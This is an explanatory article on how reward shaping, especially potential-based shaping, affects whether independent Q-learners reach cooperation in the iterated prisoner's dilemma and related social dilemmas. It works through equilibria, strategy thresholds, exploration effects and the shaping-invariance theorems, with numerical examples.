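# Reward shaping to steer learning agents toward cooperation in social dilemmas

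## Social dilemmas, independent learners and shaping rewards

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting, but all do worse when all defect than when all cooperate. Overfishing and a price war between two firms are examples. Reward shaping is a technique from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The designer adds an extra reward to the task's own reward so that the agent finds good behaviour sooner. Some researchers have tried this technique on several agents at once, hoping that agents learning independently will settle on cooperation in a social dilemma.

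Cooperation among the players may be bad for outsiders. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, study these games because of pricing software. If the algorithms of competing firms learn to keep prices high, the firms are cooperating at their customers' expense. They cite Germany's petrol stations, where learning-based pricing tools spread after 2017 and raised profit margins only when several competitors used them.

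### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

The standard small example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D), and each receives a payoff that depends on both choices:

| Own move | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = 4 | P = 1 |

T is the temptation to defect on a cooperator, R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P is the punishment for mutual defection, and S is the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone. The numbers come from *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2008), which introduced the phrase "social reward shaping" for shaping among several learners.

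Suppose the players meet once. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns a player 4 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting is one point better either way, so two players who reason like this get 1 point each when they could have had 3. If they played repeatedly and took turns exploiting each other, they would average 2 points each per round, still less than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

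If the players repeat the game with a discount factor γ of 0.9, a point earned in the next round counts for 0.9 of a point today, a point in the round after that for 0.81, and so on. Discounting can also represent a one in ten chance that the game stops after any given round. A steady payoff of r per round is then worth r/(1 − 0.9) = 10r in total, so permanent mutual cooperation is worth 30 and permanent mutual defection is worth 10. It matters that the players don't know which round is the last. If they knew, both would defect in it. They would then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they would defect there too, and so on back to the first round.

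When a game is repeated, players can react to earlier rounds. In the simplest version, each player remembers only the last round, so the state is the pair of last moves, with the player's own move first: CC, CD, DC or DD. A player in state CD cooperated last round while the other defected, and the other player sees the same round as DC. A memory-one strategy specifies a move for each state. Two examples are "always defect" and tit-for-tat, which repeats the other player's last move.

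### Best responses and equilibria

A best response is the strategy that earns an agent the most, given what the others do. Against a player who always cooperates, the best response is to always defect, which earns 4 a round, or 40 in total, compared with 30 for cooperating. Against tit-for-tat, the best response is to cooperate. Starting from CC, an agent that keeps cooperating gets 30 in total. One that defects once and then goes back to cooperating gets 4, then 0 while tit-for-tat retaliates, then 3 a round, for a total of 28.3. One that defects for good gets 4 and then 1 a round, for a total of 13.

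Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the one-round game, but the repeated game has more. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium, because a player who cooperates against a permanent defector gets 0 instead of 1 in that round and gains nothing in later rounds. Two tit-for-tat players who start by cooperating are also in equilibrium, by the sums just given.

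Two tit-for-tat players cooperate because each expects retaliation for defecting, but a player who had to retaliate would lose by it. In state CD, a player has just cooperated while the other defected, and tit-for-tat prescribes defecting next. The other player, also following tit-for-tat, will cooperate next, so the two fall into alternating retaliation and the first player earns 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on, worth about 21. Letting the defection pass would return both to CC and be worth 30. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that remain best responses to one another after every possible history, including histories that the strategies themselves would never produce. Two tit-for-tat players therefore fail to meet this condition, although two permanent defectors do meet it. Cooperative strategies can meet it too, since Babes and colleagues found that Pavlov, which cooperates if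 both players made the same choice last round and defects otherwise, is subgame-perfect against a copy of itself.

This stricter notion matters for learning agents because they make mistakes and explore, so they reach unusual histories. An agent that keeps landing in CD will eventually learn that retaliating there lowers its payoff.

So the repeated game has at least one equilibrium worth 30 to each player and another worth 10, and the definition of an equilibrium gives no reason to expect the better one. Game theorists use the term "equilibrium selection" for the question of which equilibrium the players end up in. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, recall the folk theorems, which show that most reasonably complex games that unfold over time have infinitely many Nash equilibria, some of them very bad for everyone.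 As Bertrand and colleagues stress, which equilibrium learning agents reach depends on how they learn.

### How a Q-learner learns

An independent learner learns from its own rewards and treats the other agents as part of its environment. It does not model the other agents or represent the game they are playing. The usual example in this literature is Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. Each entry estimates the total discounted reward from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory, the table has eight entries.

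After each round the agent knows the state s it was in, the action a it took, the reward r it received and the state s' it has reached, and it revises one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s', a') ]

The maximum is over the actions a' available in the new state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves toward the new estimate.

Suppose α is 0.1 and the agent, in state CC, holds an estimate of 20 for defecting. It defects, the other player cooperates, and the agent receives 4. The new state is DC, where its better action has an estimate of 10. The new evidence is 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13, so the estimate for defecting in CC becomes 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 13 = 19.3. The estimate falls even though the agent has just received the highest payoff in the game, because defecting led to a poor state. A learner with no concept of retaliation can learn to avoid provoking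 it in this way. With the learning rate of 0.01 that Babes and colleagues used, the same round would have lowered the estimate only to 19.93.

An agent that always took the action with the higher estimate might never find out that the other one is better. The common remedy is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimate. Babes and colleagues set ε to 0.1. With two actions, half of the random picks match the preferred one, so the agent chooses the action with the lower estimate in about one round in twenty.

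Q-learning works well when the other player's strategy is fixed. Any fixed memory-one strategy turns the game into a Markov decision process, an environment in which the reward and the next state depend only on the present state, the agent's action and perhaps chance. In such an environment, the agent's estimates provably approach the true values under certain conditions. Waltman and Kaymak (2006) list these in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning*: the agent stores its estimates in a table, keeps trying every action in every state, and reduces its learning rate in a suitable way. A Q-learner should therefore learn to cooperate with tit-for-tat and to exploit a player that always cooperates.

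### When the other player learns too

The guarantee no longer holds when the other player is also learning, because each learner's changes in behavior alter the other's environment. For example, an agent whose partner has so far cooperated in CC might have raised its estimate for cooperating there to 30. The partner then discovers through exploration that defecting earns a reward of 4, and starts defecting. The agent's next cooperation earns 0 and leads to CD. If the agent values CD at 10, one update at a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the estimate from 30 to 27.9, so the agent will keep cooperating for some time with a partner that now defects. By the time the agent's estimates reflect this change, the partner may have changed again, partly in response to what the agent did in the meantime.

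In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites (1996) set a variety of Q-learners to play against tit-for-tat and against other Q-learners. The agents differed in how much history they saw, whether they stored estimates in a table or a recurrent neural network, and how long they kept exploring. They all learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, which means cooperating, but had difficulty against another learner. Sandholm and Crites attributed this to the changing environment and the lack of any built-in policy for encouraging cooperation. The agents that did best saw longer histories, used tables and explored for longer. Crandall and Goodrich, in *Establishing Reputation Using Social Commitment in Repeated Games*, report that Michael Littman and Peter Stone later verified these results.

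According to Waltman and Kaymak, the agents in the 1996 experiments that had no memory of past rounds always learned to defect. This is expected, because an agent without memory cannot retaliate, which leaves permanent mutual defection as the only equilibrium. Learners that have stopped changing should be in equilibrium, since each then faces a fixed opponent and Q-learning finds best responses to fixed opponents. However, this reasoning can fail. Waltman and Kaymak analysed memoryless learners with a learning rate of 1 and almost no exploration, and showed that the outcome depends on how they explore. With ε-greedy exploration, they converge to defection. Under the Boltzmann rule, which favours an action more strongly the further its estimate lies above the other's, they converge to cooperation whenever R − P exceeds 2(P − S), even though cooperation is not an equilibrium for them. With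 payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the two quantities both equal 2, and the formula gives a long-run cooperation rate of one third.

Despite this history, Q-learners with memory can cooperate with each other. Babes and colleagues had two ordinary Q-learners with one round of memory play the running example in 1,000 runs of 40,000 rounds each, and averaged the payoff over the last 5,000 rounds of each run. The median was 2.78, close to the full-cooperation payoff of 3 after allowing for random exploration. But in a quarter of the runs the average was only about 1.5 or lower. Since the same algorithms, with the same payoffs and settings, sometimes reach cooperation and sometimes do not, a designer who wants cooperation would want to make that outcome more likely.

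### Shaping terms

The designer adds an extra reward, called the shaping term, to the agent's reward from the game. Only the agent's learning algorithm uses this term. It does not change other players' rewards, and the designer excludes it when measuring how much the agent actually earned.

Shaping terms were used for single agents well before anyone tried them in social dilemmas, and they often backfired. For example, suppose a robot earns 4 points for reaching a loading dock, which ends its task. To speed it up, the designer adds a bonus of 1 point for each step into the corridor that leads to the dock. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot just outside the corridor can earn 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 discounted points by stepping in and then going to the dock. Stepping in and out of the corridor forever earns about 5.3, so a good learner will do that and never reach the dock.

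Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of shaping to rewards that lack a particular form, which they called potential-based. The designer assigns to every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and for a move from state s to state s' adds

γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where γ is the learner's own discount factor. Give the corridor a potential of 1 and everywhere else a potential of 0. Stepping in now brings 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Stepping out brings 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which counts for −0.9 because it comes one step later. The loop earns nothing, and delivering is again the best thing to do.

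The same cancellation happens on any path. When one adds up the discounted terms along a sequence of states, the γΦ(s') from each move cancels the −Φ(s) of the next. Over an endless run only −Φ of the starting state survives (so long as the potentials stay bounded), and the agent cannot change its starting state by anything it does. Whatever was the best course of action without the shaping term is still the best with it. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also contains a converse: any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows something further about the environment. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant is harmless too, but that adds no guidance.)

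The prisoner's dilemma can illustrate both kinds of term. Suppose a designer gives an agent 2 extra points each time it cooperates. Its payoffs for cooperating rise from 3 and 0 to 5 and 2, while its payoffs for defecting remain 4 and 1. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, so the agent is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. This bonus is a payoff-changing term, which is not potential-based and can therefore alter which strategies are equilibria. Suppose the designer instead gives the state CC a potential of 10 and the other three states a potential of 0, with a discount factor of 0.9. Moving from DD to CC then adds 9 points, leaving CC for any other state subtracts 10, and staying in CC subtracts 1 each round. The penalty for staying is needed, even though the scheme is meant to favour cooperation, because losing 1 point in every later round has a discounted value of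 −9, which cancels the bonus for reaching CC.

### Reward shaping and opponent shaping

The word "shaping" has a second use in the same literature. In reward shaping, a designer alters an agent's own reward. In opponent shaping, or co-player shaping, an agent chooses its moves to influence how another agent learns, which it can do without changing anyone's reward. Meulemans and colleagues train such an agent by letting a single episode of its learning span many episodes of the game, so that it can observe how the others' policies change and learn which of its moves changed them in ways that increase its own return. The other agents, which they call naive, treat their surroundings as fixed. In earlier experiments that they review, adding one such shaping agent to a group of naive learners often led everyone away from mutual defection, although the agent was only pursuing its own return.

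The effects of the two can overlap. An agent whose altered reward makes it slower to stop cooperating will also influence what its partner learns. Babes and colleagues hoped for this when they set out to build a learner that could lead another learner as well as follow it. But in their work, the designer changed only one agent's rewards, and that agent remained an ordinary Q-learner that did not model its partner's learning.

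Adding a potential-based term does not change the game's equilibria, so permanent defection, worth 10 points, and permanent cooperation, worth 30, both remain equilibria. The term does change the rewards an agent receives each round while it is still forming its estimates. Can that change determine whether the agents settle on cooperation or defection?

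## Checking that a cooperative equilibrium exists

A potential-based term can steer agents to cooperation only if a cooperative equilibrium already exists, because the term cannot create one. Some versions of the prisoner's dilemma have none. Whether one exists depends on how long the game lasts, how much the agents remember, how heavily they discount the future and how often they explore. For a small game, a designer can check this on paper before training.

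### How long the game lasts

A single round has no cooperative equilibrium, because defecting earns a point more whatever the other player does. The same is true of a fixed number of rounds if the players know the number, because they will defect in the last round, which removes the reason to cooperate in all the earlier ones. From this argument, called backward induction, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* concludes that permanent defection is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. Other Nash equilibria exist, such as one in which a player would cooperate if the other had cooperated in round fifteen, but the other never does, so both players still defect in every round.

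According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people play long games of fixed length much as they play open-ended ones, except in the last few rounds. One explanation is that players ignore small gains. In a game of 100 rounds without discounting, against a partner that cooperates until someone defects, cooperating throughout earns 300 points and defecting only in the last round earns 301.

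A learning agent may also miss that extra point because its state contains only the last pair of moves. It then cannot tell the final round from any other, so it cannot learn to defect only there. The danger is greatest when a designer trains agents in episodes of fixed length and lets them see the round number.

For games without a known end, the folk theorem gives general conditions under which a cooperative equilibrium exists. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) states it for the repeated prisoner's dilemma: if the discount factor is high enough, any pair of payoffs that the game can produce can arise in equilibrium, provided both players get at least what they would from mutual defection. A stronger version, which Ueda (2021) cites in *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners'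 dilemma*, extends this to subgame-perfect equilibria.

In the running example, both players could therefore average 3 points a round. They could also cooperate in half of the rounds and let one player exploit the other in the rest, which would give averages of 3.5 and 1.5. The exploited player would accept this because permanent defection would give them only 1 point a round.

The theorem is of limited use to a designer. It allows strategies of any complexity, while a Q-learner with one round of memory can only learn a strategy that fits in its table. It also does not show whether a discount factor of 0.9 is high enough to sustain cooperation. The designer therefore needs to examine the strategies themselves.

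### The sixteen memory-one strategies

A deterministic memory-one strategy prescribes one move in each of the four states, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such strategies. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, checked all 16. In their model, the players take turns finding a best response while the other's strategy stays fixed. This process can settle with both players using the same strategy only if that strategy is the best response to itself in every state, so they looked for strategies that meet this condition. Babes and colleagues similarly enumerated the strategies for the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0. Both groups found the same three: always defect, Pavlov, and grim, which cooperates after CC and defects in every other state.

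| Strategy | CC | CD | DC | DD | Subgame-perfect against itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | at every γ |
| Grim | C | D | D | D | if γ > (T − R)/(T − P), here 1/3 |
| Pavlov | C | D | D | C | if γ > (T − R)/(R − P), here 1/2 |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D | only at γ = 1/3, where its moves tie |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | never |

With a discount factor of 0.9, tit-for-tat fails in CD and DD. In CD, retaliating lowers its payoff. In DD, two tit-for-tat players keep defecting forever, which is worth 10 to each. If one of them cooperated from then on, it would get 0 once and 3 in every later round, which is worth 27. The best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate in every state.

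This matters for learners that happen to start from tit-for-tat. If they take turns as in Usui and Ueda's model, the one that learns first becomes an unconditional cooperator. The other then learns to defect on it in every round, and after that the first one learns to defect too. (The exception at γ = 1/3 exists only because T + S happens to equal R + P in this game.)

### Pavlov's values and its threshold

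Two players who both follow Pavlov cooperate after any round in which they made the same choice. From a matching state (CC or DD), each therefore gets 3 points every round, which is worth 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30 with a discount factor of 0.9. After a mismatch (CD or DC), both defect once and get 1 point each. Their moves now match, so they cooperate from then on, and a mismatched state is worth 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28.

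To test whether Pavlov is the best response to itself, it is enough to check departures in which the player makes one wrong move and then returns to Pavlov. If no such departure increases the player's return from any state, then no longer sequence of departures does either. Bertrand and colleagues use this result, called the one-deviation principle, in their proof for Pavlov.

After a matching round, the partner will cooperate. Cooperating is then worth 30, while defecting earns 4 points and leads to a mismatch, for a total of 4 + 0.9 × 28 = 29.2. After a mismatch, the partner will defect. Defecting is then worth 28, while cooperating earns 0 points and leads to another mismatch, for a total of 0.9 × 28 = 25.2. Pavlov's move is therefore better in all four states.

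The same comparison gives the general condition. A player that defects after mutual cooperation gets T now and P in the next round, and is then back to R. A player that keeps cooperating gets R throughout. Their payoffs differ only in those two rounds, so cooperating is better when

R + γR > T + γP, or γ > (T − R)/(R − P).

In the running example, defecting gains 1 point now and loses 2 points one round later, so γ must exceed 1/2. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* states that Pavlov is a Nash equilibrium if the benefit a cooperator gives its partner is at least twice the cost of cooperating. This is equivalent to the condition on γ when players barely discount. Here cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other 3, more than the 2 required.

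Grim's threshold is lower because its punishment never ends. Defecting on a grim player earns 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13, which is 17 points less than the 30 earned by cooperating. With Pavlov, the difference is 0.8 points. To stay with Pavlov, a Q-learner must distinguish an estimate of 30 from one of 29.2 while both are still changing.

### When the temptation is 5

Suppose T rises from 4 to 5, a common choice in the literature, and the other payoffs stay the same. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, and taking turns exploiting each other still yields less than mutual cooperation (2.5 points a round against 3). But Pavlov's threshold becomes (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1, and a discount factor is always below 1, so Pavlov cannot be an equilibrium here. Defecting gains 2 points immediately and loses 2 points in the next round, but that loss is discounted, so it is smaller than the gain. With a discount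 factor of 0.9, defecting after mutual cooperation is worth 5 + 0.9 × 28 = 30.2, compared with 30 for continuing to cooperate.

Babes and colleagues state that with this temptation a mutually beneficial subgame-perfect equilibrium requires two rounds of history. Two rounds allow a longer punishment. For example, a strategy can defect for two rounds after any mismatch and otherwise cooperate. Play after a mismatch is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 30 = 26.2, so defecting on a cooperating partner is worth 5 + 0.9 × 26.2 = 28.6, less than the 30 from continued cooperation. A player that cooperates during the punishment gets 0 and restarts the two rounds, which is worth 23.6, while defecting as the strategy prescribes is worth 26.2 at the start and 28 after one round. The strategy is therefore subgame-perfect against itself, and a pair that follows it cooperates again three rounds after a mistake.

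Extending the agent's memory from one round to two increases its table from 8 entries to 32 and the number of deterministic strategies from 16 to 2¹⁶, or 65,536. Ueda considered that too many to solve one by one, and instead derived a condition that any equilibrium strategy must meet and gave three examples that form equilibria. A computer can still test every strategy for one fixed set of payoffs, but with three rounds of memory there are 2⁶⁴, which is too many to test. Babes and colleagues nevertheless expected the extension to longer histories to be fairly simple, because fast algorithms for finding equilibria in repeated games already exist.

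Ueda also proved that the equilibria formed by shorter-memory strategies remain equilibria when both players can remember more. So giving the agents a second round of memory can add a robust way to cooperate, but permanent defection remains an equilibrium. So does grim, which is strictly an exception to the claim that a temptation of 5 requires two rounds of memory. Its threshold is now (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2, so it is still an equilibrium at a discount factor of 0.9. However, grim is poor at sustaining cooperation once players make mistakes.

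### Grim and Pavlov under exploration

Suppose each player makes the opposite of its intended move with probability x in every round, independently of the other. For ε-greedy learners with ε = 0.1, x is 0.05.

Let m be the long-run share of rounds in which two grim players both cooperate. After such a round both intend to cooperate, and they do so again if neither slips, which has probability (1 − x)². After any other round both intend to defect, and mutual cooperation comes about only if both slip at once, with probability x². In the long run, therefore,

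m = m(1 − x)² + (1 − m)x².

Collecting the terms in m gives 2xm = x², so m = x/2. With x at 0.05, a grim pair cooperates in 2.5% of rounds and earns about 1.15 points a round, barely more than the 1.10 that two permanent defectors get with the same slips. Less exploration makes this worse, because rarer slips prolong cooperation by less than they delay the double slip needed to restore it.

Two Pavlov players do not depend on such luck, because they are in a matching state after any round in which neither or both slipped, which is about 90% of rounds here. They earn about 2.73 points a round. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* lists how often each of the sixteen strategies cooperates against itself in the limit of very rare errors. The share of cooperative moves is 0 for grim, one half for tit-for-tat and 1 for Pavlov.

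Grim does not stop being an equilibrium because of exploration. At x = 0.05 it is still the best response to itself, and a designer who only checked for equilibria would count it as a success. Pavlov, by contrast, can lose its place if the agents explore too much. Bertrand and colleagues derive the condition for it to remain an equilibrium, which in the notation used here is

γ(1 − 2x)[(1 − x)(R − P) − x(T − S)] > (1 − x)(T − R) + x(P − S).

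The right side is what a player gains immediately by defecting after a matching round. The left side is the later loss, which shrinks as x grows because a partner that often slips produces mismatches whatever the player does. With the payoffs from the running example, the condition becomes 0.9(1 − 2x)(2 − 6x) > 1. It holds for x up to about 0.10, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.20. At x = 0.05 the left side is 1.38, so the advantage of cooperating is less than 0.4 points, down from 0.8 at x = 0.

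### Learners without memory

An agent that remembers nothing is in the same state in every round. *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* notes that such an agent can only use unconditional strategies. Two of these agents cannot retaliate against each other, so they have no cooperative equilibrium at any discount factor.

A potential-based term cannot help agents with only one state learn to cooperate. There is only one potential, so the term is γΦ − Φ in every round, whichever move the agent makes. With γ = 0.9, a potential of 30 subtracts 3 points each round. The payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 become 1, 0, −2 and −3, and defecting still earns one point more than cooperating.

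The constant can still affect the early rounds. Babes and colleagues point out that a potential-based term has the same effect on a Q-learner as adding the potential to its starting estimates. A potential of 30 is the same as starting both estimates 30 points higher. Each move then earns less than the agent estimated, so the agent switches between them for a while and tries both more thoroughly. This more optimistic start gives the agent no information about which move is better.

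Memoryless learners do sometimes cooperate, as those with Boltzmann exploration did in Waltman and Kaymak's analysis. Bertrand and colleagues summarise later work by Banchio and Mantegazza on a deterministic, averaged version of Q-learning. This version always has an equilibrium in which defecting has the higher estimated value, and never one in which cooperating does. For some exploration rates and payoffs, it also has an equilibrium in which the two estimates are equal and the agents cooperate part of the time. Bertrand and colleagues describe this equilibrium as an artefact of the agents' lack of memory. Neither agent deters the other from defecting, so one that learned to defect consistently would gain by it.

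### A checklist

For a small repeated game, the check comes down to a few steps:

- Look at what the agents can see of the horizon. If their state includes the round number and the episodes have a fixed length, remove the number or let the episodes end at random.
- List the strategies that the agents' memory allows, and test each against itself with one departure at a time. If only permanent defection passes, give the agents more memory or change the payoffs.
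- Compare the discount factor in the learning rule with the strategy's threshold, and leave a margin. At 0.6 Pavlov still qualifies in the running example, but cooperating is then only 0.2 points better than defecting.
- Repeat the test with the slips that exploration will cause, and work out what the pair would earn.

The calculations above also assume that both players move simultaneously, and the answer can change if they alternate. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* reports that, once players make errors, every stable cooperative memory-one strategy in the alternating game must randomise after mutual defection, cooperating with a probability that depends on the payoffs and the error rate. An ε-greedy learner cannot represent such a probability because it has one preferred move in each state and a fixed rate of random moves. In the alternating game with errors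 in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, two unconditional cooperators scored 190, two Pavlov players scored 106.5 because they did not correct their errors, and two grim players scored 28.1.

### Dilemmas with many states

In a fishery, the state would include the size of the stock as well as what the others did last season. Cooperating then means following a pattern of restraint rather than making a single move, and a player who punishes others may damage the stock for itself too. A designer has to find the best response for every combination of stock and history, without a short list of candidate strategies to check. Babes and colleagues expected such games, which they call stochastic games, to be a harder extension than longer histories.

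One way around this is to study a smaller game with the same conflict. Perera and colleagues did so for households that schedule electrical appliances when the price rises with total demand. In their full simulation, each household learned its own schedule, and costs ended up well above what a central planner could achieve. But the learning was noisy and there were many parameters to tune, so they could not see clearly how a change in payoffs would affect the outcome.

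Their simplest example has two households that both prefer the same time slot. If both use it, each pays 500 dollars. If one moves to the other half of the day, it pays 550, including the inconvenience, and the other pays 250. Neither wants to be the one to move, but if they took turns they would average 400. The reduced game puts these costs on a scale where having the preferred slot to oneself costs 0, sharing it costs 1 and moving away alone costs 1 + p. In the example, p is 0.2. The household that moves first pays 1 + p in every second round, and this is cheaper than sharing for ever if

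(1 + p)/(1 − γ²) < 1/(1 − γ), or p < γ.

This clearly holds at a discount factor of 0.9, so the households have a cooperative equilibrium in which one starts at the preferred time, the other starts away from it, and each then copies the other's last choice.

Perera and colleagues tested only for Nash equilibria, however, and the stricter test gives a different answer. Suppose one household forgets to move, so that both use the preferred slot. Each then copies the other, so both stay there and each loses 1 per round, or 10 in total. If one of them moved away once, the alternation would start again and that household would lose 1.2/0.19, or about 6.3, in total. Copying is therefore not the best response in that situation whenever p is below γ, the same condition that makes taking turns worthwhile. Learners that explore will eventually reach that situation, so the copying strategy has the same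 weakness as tit-for-tat.

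## What a potential-based term can and cannot change

Once a designer has found a cooperative equilibrium, a potential-based term can help agents reach it a great deal under some learning algorithms and not at all under others.

### Equilibria stay where they were

Suppose an agent starts in state s₀, plays T rounds and ends in state s_T. If G is its discounted return from the game alone, then, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) writes it, its return with the shaping term is

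G' = G + γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials in between cancel, as they did for the robot in the corridor, and the term with s_T shrinks as the game goes on. With a potential of 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, it is 0.05 points after 50 rounds. In an endless game, only −Φ(s₀) is left, whatever strategy the agent follows.

Without the shaping term, an agent in CC facing a tit-for-tat player gets a value of 30 from cooperating throughout, 28.3 from defecting once and 13 from defecting for good. With the earlier potential of 10 for CC and 0 elsewhere, the term lowers each value by 10, to 20, 18.3 and 3, so cooperating throughout is still best by the same margin.

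This holds for any fixed strategies of the other players, so the term changes neither an agent's best responses nor the game's equilibria. The designer can shape any number of agents, each with its own potential, because one agent's shaping term never enters another's rewards. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved this for stochastic games with any number of players.

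*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) proves the same result by a different method. It requires an equilibrium strategy to be a best response from every state, which for memory-one strategies amounts to subgame perfection. It also extends the converse by Ng and colleagues to games. A shaping term that is not potential-based may change the equilibria of some game, but it need not change them in every game. For example, a bonus of 0.5 points for each cooperative move is not potential-based, but permanent defection remains an equilibrium of the running example, because cooperating with a defector would earn 0.5 points instead of 1.

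A more recent result, from *ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026), applies to rewards that an algorithm learns from data. If the other agents' strategies are fixed and a new reward function ranks every course the game could take in the same order as the old one, the remaining agent's best responses do not change. The proof assumes an environment without randomness. A potential-based term meets the ranking condition because it lowers the return of every course from a given start by the same amount.

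A designer therefore cannot use a potential to make a strategy a best response if it is not already one under the agents' original rewards.

The cancellation also depends on applying the term to every move, including the first. Before the first round there are no previous moves, so the designer needs a separate starting state with its own potential, such as 0. If the designer adds the term only from the second round on, opening with mutual cooperation lowers the agent's return by 0.9 × 10 = 9 points, while any other opening leaves it unchanged. Against a tit-for-tat player that starts by cooperating, the return from cooperating throughout then falls from 30 to 21. Defecting in the first round and cooperating afterwards still returns 28.3, so the agent does better by opening with a defection.

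*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that games that end need a potential of 0 in their terminal states. It also cites a later result by Devlin and Kudenko that the designer can change the potentials during training. The sum still cancels if the amount subtracted when the agent leaves a state equals the amount credited when it arrived.

### The term as a different starting table

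A potential-based term leaves the best responses unchanged, but it can still change what Q-learners learn because adding it is equivalent to giving them different starting estimates. Babes and colleagues pointed out this equivalence, and Wiewiora (2003) proved it in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*.

Compare two Q-learners. The first receives the shaping term. The second does not, but its table starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. Suppose that, at some point in training, the second table still equals the first plus Φ(s). Both agents now take action a in state s, receive r from the game and reach s'. For the first agent, the new evidence exceeds the old estimate by

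r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a).

For the second, it exceeds the old estimate by

r + γ max [Q(s', a') + Φ(s')] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

Φ(s') is the same for every action a', so we can move it outside the maximum, which shows that the two expressions are equal. Both agents therefore change their entries by the same amount. Since the tables differed by Φ(s) at the start, they still differ by Φ(s) after every round.

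The two agents also choose their moves in the same way, because the second table adds the same number to both actions within a state, and the usual rules for choosing a move depend only on the difference between the estimates. Wiewiora lists greedy choice, ε-greedy exploration and the Boltzmann rule among these rules. He also extends the result to Sarsa and other methods that, like Q-learning, revise an estimate using the estimate for the next state.

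Devlin and Kudenko showed that the proof still holds when several agents learn together. Each round's record includes the other agents' moves and rewards, but each agent's own updates take the same form. Nothing the other agents observe would distinguish a partner that receives a shaping term from one that started with a different table.

A designer with a small table of estimates can therefore write the potential into the table and leave the rewards unchanged. This is harder when a neural network produces the estimates, because the network has no separate entries to fill in. Devlin and Kudenko consider the shaping term more practical in that case.

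Because the potential is added to whatever the table already contains, even a perfect potential can help little if the starting values are wrong. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested this with a single agent on a 25-by-25 grid, using the true value of each square as its potential. The best action in each square then has a shaped value of exactly 0, and worse actions have negative values. If the table starts at 0, the best action's estimate never changes, so the agent cannot distinguish it from untried actions. If the table starts slightly below 0, the estimate rises as soon as the agent tries the best action.

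### From a different start to a different equilibrium

A potential raises the estimated values of cooperating and defecting in a state by the same amount, so it does not directly favour cooperation. It has its effect one step later, when the agent compares moves that lead to different states.

Consider a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1 whose estimates all start at 0. After ten rounds of mutual defection, its estimate for defecting in DD is about 1. Then both players happen to explore in the same round and cooperate. Without a shaping term, the estimate for cooperating in DD rises to 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so the agent will still prefer to defect when it next reaches DD. With a potential of 10 for CC, moving there adds 9 points, so the estimate rises to 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 and the agent will prefer to cooperate in DD.

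The term also changes what the agent first learns in CC. If an unshaped agent tries each move there once while its partner cooperates, its estimates rise to 0.3 for cooperating and 0.4 for defecting. Defecting looks better because the agent has not yet learned what it leads to. A shaped agent loses 1 point for staying in CC and 10 for leaving, so its estimates become 0.2 for cooperating and −0.6 for defecting.

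If the partner never changed its strategy, these early differences would disappear as the estimates approached their true values, and the potential would affect only how quickly the agent learned. But if the partner is also learning, the early differences change what it experiences. If the shaped agent cooperates more often, the partner has more chances to learn what mutual cooperation is worth and more chances to learn that it can exploit the agent. By the time the potential's effect has worn off, both agents may have settled into strategies they would not otherwise have learned.

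Devlin and Kudenko use this to explain how shaping can change the outcome without changing the equilibria. They cite Wellman and Hu, who found that the strategies a group of learners settled on depended heavily on the learners' initial beliefs. Devlin and Kudenko note that shaping can make the outcome better or worse, and that a poor potential can keep agents away from an equilibrium they would have found without it.

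### An experiment with a coordination game

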